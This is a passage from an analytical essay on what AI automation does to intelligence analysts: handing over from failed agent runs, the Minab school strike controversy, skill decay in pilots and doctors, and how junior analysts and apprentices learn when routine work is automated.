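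In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This is moderately good news for a human who takes over, because reading the whole record will often reveal the answer. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these Claude placed the start of the problem earlier in the run than they did. This may be partly because the annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run, rather than the step where the problem began.

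Wang and colleagues' results suggest that someone who takes over should be wary of starting from the point where the trouble became obvious. Returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Similarly, an intelligence service would gain little by running last month's reports through the same faulty filter. However, the study did not cover human supervisors, and an agent's log is much tidier than a country's politics.

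### A crisis after months of summaries

Suppose an analyst covers a small country where little has happened. For six months, software has condensed about 40 reports a day into one page, which the analyst has read every morning. Then part of the army leaves its barracks, and the analyst has to brief a minister the next day.

The pages have covered about 7,200 reports. At two minutes each, reading them all would take 240 hours, or six working weeks. The analyst has 20 hours before the briefing, enough to read 600 of them, or one in twelve. The software can find those 600 in moments and answer questions about the other 6,600. But the analyst has to know what to ask, and may not think to ask about a quarrel between two generals if the summaries never mentioned it.

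This is still better than starting from nothing, which has always been common in intelligence work. But six months of clear summaries may give a supervisor a false sense of knowing the problem. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative, and that colleagues who share such work can spread an "illusion of understanding".

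Edmondson's September 2026 warning about platforms that reward speed helps explain how a conscientious analyst could end up like this. Edmondson calls the pressures selection effects and describes them as structural rather than intentional. Nobody tells the analyst to stop thinking, but each morning the summary is good enough, the readers want an answer quickly, and an afternoon with the original reports produces nothing that anyone can see. These pressures also make it harder to maintain "epistemic restraint", the habit of claiming no more than the evidence supports.

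Edmondson wants analysts to make their choice of posture explicit, which presumably means saying whether a judgement is a quick reading or a considered one. The analyst in the example would then tell the minister that the briefing comes mostly from machine summaries. The analyst would still lack the missing knowledge, but the minister would know how far to trust the answer.

Decision-makers may soon have no independent picture of events. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* anticipates policymakers querying intelligence platforms directly, so that intelligence becomes "the environment in which they decide". It also predicts that trusted human judgement will become more valuable as information moves faster. That may be true, but if a minister and an analyst have both been reading the same summaries, their agreement is weak evidence that they are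 right.

We do not know how much of this happens in practice. The experiments lasted hours at most, and the participants had never followed a subject closely before a machine took it over. An analyst who has covered the same country for ten years brings a great deal of older knowledge to the crisis, which should help them understand it unless the country has changed in ways the summaries left out.

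### The strike on the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 made these questions a subject of public debate. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

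A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams can work at once and planners may prepare targets long before a war. It also does not show what the software contributed to the decision to strike the school.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI for the strike. Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The system reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November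 2026.

The explanations in the press differ considerably, but more than one could be true. If the file on the building was out of date, a careful officer working from the same file without any software could have approved the same strike. If somebody gave a warning and others ignored it, at least one person understood the situation, and the failure was in the response to the warning. If people relied too much on AI, they accepted something from the system that they could and should have questioned. Only this last explanation clearly concerns the supervision of software, and even then the cause might be deference or lack of time rather than a poor grasp of the situation.

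To tell these apart, investigators would need information that is not public: the date of the newest image anyone examined, what the software displayed about the building, who raised doubts and with whom, and how much time the person who approved the strike had to look.

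## Do experienced analysts lose skills that software now exercises?

Bainbridge expected experienced supervisors to lose their skills through lack of practice. No intelligence service appears to have published a study of whether this has happened to its analysts, though one may have tested them in secret. The available evidence comes from studies of pilots, doctors and laboratory volunteers, and it applies to some parts of an analyst's work much better than others.

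### Three reasons for a poor score

Suppose a service switches off its triage software for a day, and an analyst who used to find nine in ten launchers finds only seven in ten. The analyst may have lost the ability to recognise them, or may still have it but be trying less hard after getting used to software doing most of the looking. The analyst may also still be relying on the software, half expecting a box to appear around anything important.

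Gan and Gan (2026) conclude in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that studies of pilots and doctors have found weaker unaided performance but have not isolated the mechanism. A service could try to isolate it by running the following tests on its own analysts.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Assign analysts at random to use software or sort by hand. Test everyone before the start and a year later, without software, on images with known answers, and reward them for each launcher found. | The software group has fallen behind despite trying hard, and catches up only after practice. |
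| Reduced effort | Give analysts who use software an unaided test, and offer a reward to a random half. | The rewarded half does much better straight away. |
| Reliance on the aid | Show everyone the same unmarked images, but tell a random half that software has already checked them. | The half who believe this miss more launchers. |

Of the three tests, only the year-long one could show that software caused a lasting loss of skill. It is also the most demanding to run, because some analysts have to work without the software.

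### What happens to a skill that nobody uses

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on how well people retain skills they have stopped using. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises their findings. People tested within a day of learning had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to the bottom tenth.

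Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, by an average of 1.15 standard deviations compared with 0.75. Accuracy fell by 1.02 standard deviations and speed by 0.33. Both comparisons are discouraging for intelligence analysis, which is mental work that depends on accuracy. However, half of the results came from gaps of a week or less and only about 2% from gaps of more than a year, so the figure of 1.4 is based on roughly four results.

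A later meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found greater losses on mentally demanding tasks, but only modest losses on complex ones. Intelligence analysis is both, so it is hard to know which finding applies.

The largest review so far, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gain in speed after 13 months. These figures are more reliable, but they can't be applied directly to judging whether a source is lying, because the review covers only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube.

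People also tend to relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them. Tatel describes a researcher named Swift, who taught himself to type over 50 days in the early 1900s, stopped for more than two years, and then needed much less practice to relearn it. An intelligence service could tolerate some decay if it expected a few weeks' warning before it needed the skill.

Most people in this research had recently learned a skill and then stopped using it altogether. A supervising analyst still looks at images every day and may have 15 years of practice, so the rates of loss probably overstate how much skill such an analyst loses. Pilots are a better comparison because they keep working alongside the automation.

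### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. They flew with varying amounts of automation while the researchers counted errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

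Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off. The pilots could still fly this way reasonably well. On arrival at the airport, they missed 10% of their altitude assignments, compared with 2% on autopilot, and 15% of their speed assignments, compared with 8%. These differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble with an aborted landing, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments with one of the two manual settings.

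None of the pilots practised navigating without the flight computer, and they did much worse at it. Fifteen could still tune a radio beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the older equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and only one completed the exercise without a navigation error. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of this, rely on it and update it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

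The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and then made instruments fail. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 drifted off their assigned altitude.

These results suggest that the thinking skills needed for manual flight fade sooner than the handling skills, which agrees with the earlier research on mental and physical tasks. They don't prove it, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they came to depend on automation, and navigating from beacons may be harder than steering. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had lost the skill because they had fallen out of the habit of following the flight, but the pilots may just have been paying less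 attention that day.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who make just a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

This result and the finding that manual control holds up well can both be true, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots deviated on average, which would also reveal mild rustiness. Gillen (2010), however, reported in *Diminishing Skills?* that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline licence when they flew basic manoeuvres without automation.

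Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, and long-haul pilots make fewer landings of any kind, so automation is only one possible reason for the difference. The finding about recent practice may matter more for intelligence work. If it holds for analysts, a service cannot assume that someone with 20 years' experience can still search an unmarked image well.

### The colonoscopy study

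Doctors who look for growths in the bowel do something closer to image analysis. They search a picture for small targets, and software can mark anything suspicious. Their work differs in that growths are much more common than missile launchers and the doctor steers the camera.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the software, the date of each examination determined whether it was switched on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre,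 while the doctors were getting used to the software.

The share of patients in whom a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be trivial or very large. Advanced adenomas are more dangerous, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

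On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was about three points higher than on days when it was off, but both rates were below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced. Someone who compared only days with and without the software would have credited it with a gain. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why randomised trials have found such large benefits from AI. An intelligence service could make the same mistake if it measured how well its analysts worked without triage software only after they had got used to it.

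### Why the study cannot settle the cause

After AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined, effectively at random, which patients had it, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 changed the result little. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the researchers could not fully adjust for it.

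The doctors were also busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take people off their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors in a hurry might look less carefully, with or without AI, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

Another possible cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Its rate in the first three months may have been high by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

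A comparison group of similar doctors who never got the software would have helped with most of these problems. If their detection rate had also fallen that winter, AI could hardly have been the cause. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work both with and without exposure to AI, in random order.

Even if AI did cause the fall, lost skill may not be the reason. In the second period, the doctors carried out 648 examinations without AI, only 18% fewer than in the first. It would be surprising if people with decades of experience lost an ability within three months while still using it so often. Reduced effort or a habit of relying on the marker seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues also lean towards over-reliance, and suggest that doctors become less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy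 with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

### Studies that found no loss

The most useful later trial reached a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

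| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved with AI, and neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. The trial was planned in advance and covered more examinations than the Polish study. But for the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to what Budzyń and colleagues found. These doctors also didn't measurably benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

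The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the last measurement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. The findings of the two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, therefore do not necessarily conflict. A quick recovery would fit reliance on the software or reduced effort better than lost skill, though the Norwegian doctors also did many examinations in the last phase and could have regained skill through practice.

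A Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years also gives little sign of decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a modest loss, and AI was not randomly assigned.

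Neither study repeated the Polish design, so neither is a direct failed replication. Together they make a large, lasting loss of skill seem less likely, at least among doctors who still examine patients themselves. They are weaker evidence against such a loss in analysts who have to switch between software and unaided work, as the Polish doctors did.

### Which of an analyst's skills are at risk?

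Recognising equipment is the analyst's task that most resembles what these doctors do, and triage software does it directly. Analysts still see launchers, though. In the earlier example the software flags 18 images of them a day, more than the analysts would have found by hand, so they may keep their knowledge of what a launcher looks like. But they get far less practice at finding an unmarked one in a cluttered picture. A service that tested its analysts on close-up photographs of vehicles might not notice that they had become worse at searching.

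Judging a source depends partly on knowing facts, such as the source's tendency to exaggerate when short of money. An analyst may forget these, but the service can keep them on file. Judging a source also depends on the habit of asking how the source could know and whether anyone else reports the same thing. This habit is a bit like comparing one altimeter with another, which five of the 16 pilots neglected to do. Ranking and filtering leave these questions to the analyst, so there is no obvious reason for the habit to fade. It might fade if software merges forty reports into one summary, because the software then does much of this work. That is a guess, since none of these studies tested anything very close to judging a source.

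The skill of noticing what is missing is probably more vulnerable to loss. Analysts notice that fuel trucks are missing only if they expected to see them. The pilots had similar trouble keeping the next step of the flight in mind, and they at least had a chart to look at. Analysts form many of their expectations from routine items, which a filter is likely to discard.

A poor result here could easily come from unfamiliarity rather than lost skill. To tell them apart, a service could give an analyst a month of unfiltered reports on a country and remove one regular source halfway through. An analyst who noticed that the source was missing would still have the skill, and would have done poorly before only because they lacked the material to use it on.

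Forming rival hypotheses has something in common with working out why cockpit instruments disagree. Nine of the 16 pilots correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator, and those who said they practised such problems in training did no better than the rest on any of the failures. But the pilots had to think while flying, whereas an analyst can usually take an afternoon. Triage software also leaves forming hypotheses to people, unless it goes on to draft key judgements.

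By this reasoning, analysts who use software for triage are most likely to lose their skill at searching unmarked images and noticing what is missing. Their skill at judging sources and forming hypotheses becomes more at risk as software is also used for summarising and drafting.

### Skills that may deserve to lapse

An intelligence service does not have to preserve every skill its analysts once had. Few people would want analysts to count parked lorries by hand just to stay in practice, provided someone can check the software's count when it matters.

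Better results can also be worth some loss of unaided skill. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) reported in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* on a study in which randomly selected hospitals for US veterans received detection software. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose by four percentage points at hospitals with the software and fell slightly at the others, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The study did not test how well doctors worked without the software, but most patients would presumably care more about the overall result.

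*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents an economic model in which keeping a worker involved in a task that AI does better lowers output today but preserves a skill the firm will need if the AI fails. In the simplest version, where workers cannot leave for another employer, preserving that skill is the only reason to keep them involved. The firm needs the skill less often when the AI is more reliable.

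The launcher example gives a rough estimate of when practicing by hand is worthwhile. Analysts find 12 launchers a day with the software and five by hand. If they sort by hand on 12 days a year to stay in practice, they find 84 fewer launchers. Suppose this practice lets them find five a day rather than three whenever the software is unavailable. The software would have to be unavailable for 42 days a year for the practice to make up for those 84 launchers.

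This calculation undervalues practice, because analysts could train on old images at much lower cost. It also gives their skill no value while the software is running, although a practised analyst may spot launchers that the software misses. The case for letting a skill lapse is therefore much stronger for counting lorries than for recognising launchers.

Time saved on sorting could also make analysts better at the harder parts of their work. The pilots' experience is not encouraging, since they thought about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer and 5% without it. But pilots have to stay in the cockpit and watch, while analysts can turn to other work. Working out why a brigade moved, for example, gives an analyst practice in forming hypotheses, which sorting by hand did not.

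## How junior analysts learn when entry-level work is automated

Veteran analysts can lose their skills, but people who join an intelligence service after software has taken over the sorting may never acquire them. Bainbridge expected the same of the operators who came after the first supervisors of automated plants. The danger to junior analysts depends on how much their predecessors learned from sorting and whether juniors can learn the same things another way.

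### What the chores taught

Analysts have mostly learned through apprenticeship, doing entry-level work while experienced colleagues correct it. The anthropologist Rob Johnston described this in *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), published by the Center for the Study of Intelligence, after 489 interviews and long periods observing analysts at work. He started four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and acknowledged that anger about them might have influenced what people told him.

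Several agencies had no basic training for analysts, or had only just introduced it, and relied on experience and informal mentoring. One analyst said colleagues had assumed anyone with a master's degree could work out what to do. Many of the courses that did exist spent a lot of time on briefings, writing and paperwork. Johnston also cites a paper by Stephen Marrin whose title calls the CIA's own school for analysts "a step in the right direction".

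When analysts got a question, they first read what their office had published on the subject, then went through the incoming messages, which they called traffic. One told Johnston that the earlier reports gave "a good idea of the pattern", and therefore of what to look for. The table lists what junior analysts could plausibly learn from four common chores. Nobody seems to have measured this, so the middle column is inferred from descriptions of the work.

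| Chore | What a junior can learn | What is left once software does it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting traffic | How much of it is routine, and how each source usually reports | Reading what the software ranks highly |
| Counting vehicles in images | What a base looks like on an ordinary day | Accepting or rejecting labels |
| Keeping files on people and units | Who answers to whom, and which facts conflict | Asking a chatbot |
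| Drafting, and getting the draft back with corrections | How strong a claim the evidence will bear | Editing a machine's draft |

Johnston writes that experts need to store tens of thousands of cases before they can recognise patterns. Juniors who supervise software can still see that many. In the launcher example, the software flags 118 images a day, so a junior who checks them all sees about 26,000 in a working year of 220 days, nearly 4,000 of them with launchers. A junior who looked through 500 unsorted images a day would see 110,000, but only 220 to 1,100 launchers, depending on how well they chose where to look. A junior who supervises software therefore sees far more launchers than earlier recruits did, but hardly any ordinary images and none of the launchers that the software misses.

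The old apprenticeship had serious faults too. Analysts told Johnston that their agencies were reluctant to change a published judgement, and juniors soon noticed. One analyst, who had written a piece disagreeing with the office's position when new to the job, said, "I'm more careful about that now." Johnston also cites more than 200 experiments in which experts generally forecast no better than simple statistical models, although they were much better than novices at explaining events and solving problems in their field. Such an apprenticeship probably teaches people to recognise and explain things better than it teaches them to predict.

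### Warnings from inside the profession

Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University, whose June 2026 essay warned of an "illusion of understanding", also argues that writing with AI can reduce the back-and-forth with mentors through which juniors learn to understand problems and develop judgement. This might happen when software tidies a junior's muddled paragraph. A senior colleague would once have returned it with a question in the margin, but may now find nothing to ask about, even though the junior could not defend it.

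Bacastow (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping GEOINT Career Pathways*, makes a similar case about imagery and location data. Recruits traditionally cleaned data, reviewed images and attached coordinates to records (geocoding). These tasks were tedious, but they gave people room to make mistakes and see how the work fitted together. Bacastow, of Penn State University, once told an employer that a university provides the foundation and the workplace teaches the tradecraft. He now thinks this division may have to change, because AI is taking over the tasks that taught tradecraft.

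Pfaff and Bacastow offer arguments but no measurements of junior analysts. Bacastow relies largely on a newspaper article about graduates in business. Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, make the same argument about professional work in general, also without data. They say junior employees used to produce analysis and develop judgement through the same tasks, and that AI separates the two.

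Interviews with junior software developers offer a partial check on Pfaff's claim. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) found that in 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because AI told them. They still asked about the project's conventions, the rules of the business and the overall design. Juniors and mentors therefore seem to talk less, but they still discuss the subjects on which mentors have most to offer. Losing the basic questions can still do harm, because such a question can reveal to a senior colleague that a junior has misunderstood something larger. Most of the developers also thought they learned less deeply with AI, though the impressions of so few people cannot show whether they did.

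### Surgeons who no longer need an assistant

The most detailed fieldwork on trainees and new machines comes from operating theatres. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals, then interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. He watched 94 operations totalling 478 hours, according to an article he wrote that is quoted in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022).

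A traditional open operation usually takes four hands, so the surgeon needs a trainee and lets them do more as they improve. A surgical robot has four arms, and one expert can control all of them from a console. UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) reports that trainees in robotic surgery held a tool that cleared smoke and fluid, or watched from a second console. The researcher Matt Beane estimates that they got a tenth to a twentieth as much practice as in open surgery. When they did operate, the senior surgeon corrected them constantly in front of everyone and kept taking back the controls. Many qualified to use the robot without having learned crucial skills.

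A small minority learned anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. Some concentrated on robotic surgery while still at medical school, at the expense of their general training. Others spent long hours practising on simulators and watching recorded operations, or operated with little supervision. An intelligence service could not rely on its juniors to learn this way, because they can't take secret reports home to practise on.

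The comparison is close because the robot did not automate any surgical decisions. It only allowed an expert to work without a helper, as summarising and drafting software does for a senior analyst. But a surgeon has a good reason to take the controls from a struggling trainee, whereas a junior analyst's bad draft harms nobody if a colleague corrects it before it goes out. An intelligence service can therefore let its juniors fail more often than a hospital can. Hospitals have also adapted. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, holds a yearly course in which senior trainees practise parts of two operations on a robot and get immediate feedback.

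Beane relied on senior surgeons to judge which trainees were good and did not test the trainees' skill himself. He has strong evidence of how they lost practice, but weaker evidence of how much worse they became.

### Learning a programming library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, measured learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. A random half could consult a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

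The group with AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap the paper reports as 17%. They were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor most needs. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned from making more mistakes and having to fix them.

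The average conceals large differences between people who used the assistant in different ways.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then gradually handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
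| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the two who scored 86% might have done well however they used it. Like the people who scored 39%, they had the assistant write their code, but they differed mainly in that they asked questions about the code afterwards. A manager who looked only at the finished work could not have told the two groups apart.

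More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, so they were learning one new tool, whereas a junior analyst is learning a profession. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not show how long the difference lasted. However, the assistant was a fairly old model that people had to question in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents that do the work with little prompting, and intelligence services are now planning to use them.

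In the first of their early trials, 35% of the people they told to work without AI used it anyway. A service can monitor its own computers, but it should not assume that juniors under pressure to finish will avoid a tool on their desks just because they were told to.

### Pupils who lost their AI tutor

The same pattern appeared in a much larger trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot got 48% better marks on the practice problems than pupils without AI. When the researchers took the chatbot away, the same pupils got 17% lower marks than those who had never had it.

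Other pupils used a version instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice marks were 127% better, but once the AI was taken away, they did only about as well as the pupils who had practised without it. This design was clearly better, but the practice marks were still a poor measure of what the pupils had learned. A service would likewise learn little about its juniors' abilities from the quality of the reports they write with AI.

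According to PsyPost, most pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, and the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Current models would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which might remove some of the harm, but a pupil who copies a correct answer still hasn't practised. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

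Other trials have produced conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In trials with a total of 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally. But Contractor and Reyes, with 211 people, found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage when they worked alone.

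Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a population. The companies that record millions of conversations with AI do not test what users can do alone, and the experiments that do test this are small. These experiments suggest that how much a junior analyst learns depends largely on whether the analyst or the AI does the thinking. This is uncertain, because researchers have assigned people to different kinds of assistant but have not controlled how people used them.

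### Are employers hiring fewer juniors?

Junior analysts can learn on the job only if someone hires them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites five studies from 2024 to 2026 that compare age groups and occupations and suggest that young workers have done worse, relative to older ones, in occupations where AI can do more of the work. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) reports that entry-level hiring has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while hiring of experienced people has not.

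*The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, reports that unemployment among new American graduates had risen by 30% since the pandemic, compared with 18% for all workers. Garicano also cites the investment firm SignalFire, which tracks 650 million LinkedIn profiles and found a 25% fall in the hiring of new graduates. One technology executive told the *New York Times* that his company no longer hired software engineers below mid-level, which usually takes three to seven years to reach.

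The executive blamed AI, but the figures do not show that he was right about the wider economy. Garicano calls them the weakest type of correlation, and points out that companies have been correcting for hiring too many people in 2021. The comparisons between age groups are better evidence, because they can rule out a slump that affects everyone in an occupation equally. They are less able to rule out a slump that affects juniors most, which can happen because companies that want to shrink often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. AI is probably part of the explanation, but it is hard to say how large a part.

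None of these figures covers intelligence services, where recruitment depends heavily on budgets and security clearances. A service could also keep hiring as many juniors as before but give them work that teaches them less.

### Why an employer might stop training

Garicano and Luis Rayo set out a theory of what AI does to apprenticeships in *Training in the Age of AI*. It works as follows:

1. A junior wants to learn what a senior colleague knows, but has no money to pay for it and cannot credibly promise to pay later.
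2. The junior pays with labour instead, doing menial work for less than it is worth.
3. The senior passes on knowledge gradually, because a junior who has learned everything can leave.
4. AI starts to do the menial work almost for free, so a junior has nothing to offer until they know more than AI does.
5. AI also makes fully trained people more productive, so there is more for a junior to learn and more for a senior to gain by teaching it.

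Whether apprenticeships survive depends on the balance between the last two steps. Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as the novice, training is sure to be at least as profitable as before AI.

A simplified calculation shows where this number comes from. Suppose a trained person produces Y a year, a junior's output rises in step with their knowledge, and the interest rate is r. A junior who can produce x a year could leave and earn x every year, which is worth x/r today. To keep them working unpaid, the senior has to teach just fast enough for x to grow at the rate r. If the junior starts work with an output of x₀, training takes

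T = (1/r) × ln(Y/x₀)

years. The junior's output grows at the same rate as the senior discounts the future, so each year of it is worth x₀ today, and the senior earns x₀ × T in all. A low x₀ means a long training in which the junior produces little, while a high x₀ means a productive junior who soon leaves. The senior does best with x₀ = Y/e, which makes the training last 1/r years. If AI can already produce more than Y/e, the senior has to start the junior at a higher level than that, and earns less.

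With an interest rate of 10%, the results are:

| Output of AI alone | Output of a trained person | Length of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 10 years | 368 |
| 60 | 100 | 5.1 years | 306 |
| 80 | 100 | 2.2 years | 179 |
| 90 | 100 | 1.1 years | 95 |
| 60 | 200 | 10 years | 736 |

If teaching a junior takes time worth 200 to the senior, and a trained person produces 100, the senior will stop taking juniors once AI can produce about 77, even though a trained person is still 30% more productive than AI. In the last row, AI has doubled what trained people can produce, and teaching is more profitable than in any earlier row.

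Competition between employers makes the problem worse. The economist Gary Becker observed that a company has little reason to pay for skills that an employee can take to a rival. Professional firms could still afford to train juniors because they charged clients for the juniors' work. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a new lawyer to review contracts. These fees covered the cost of training even if the lawyer later left. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm must pay for the training itself, and a competitor may get the benefit. Each firm would then do better to hire people trained elsewhere, but if every firm tries this, none will train new staff.

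Ide reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any jobs disappear. In this model, juniors acquire the skill of whichever expert they work with. When software lets the best experts manage with fewer juniors, the other juniors learn from worse experts and later pass on what they learned. Juniors would pay to work with the best, but they have no savings and cannot accept a wage below zero, and the experts ignore what future generations lose. But if software saves experts so much time that each can take on more work and therefore more juniors, skills spread faster.

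These are theories about incentives, and how well they describe any real employer is an open question.

### Would a secret service do the same?

An intelligence service pays its junior analysts from a public budget and doesn't bill clients for their hours, so it loses no revenue when software takes over their routine tasks. It often pays them for a year or more before they are much use, but it can't easily replace training by hiring experienced analysts from outside, because few people have done the work and fewer still hold a clearance.

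This ought to make an intelligence service more willing to train than a law firm, and the model by Singh and colleagues supports that view. An employer whose workers cannot leave gives the least skilled the most hands-on work, because they have the most to learn and the employer may need them when the AI fails. An employer that has to compete for staff may concentrate on its more skilled workers instead, because they care most about a job that builds their skills.

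But analysts can leave for a contractor or another agency, and many military analysts move on after three or four years. The United States has more than a dozen agencies that employ analysts, and Johnston found that those with training programmes ran them separately and for their own purposes. Each agency could therefore be tempted to save money on training and recruit from the others, much as law firms might.

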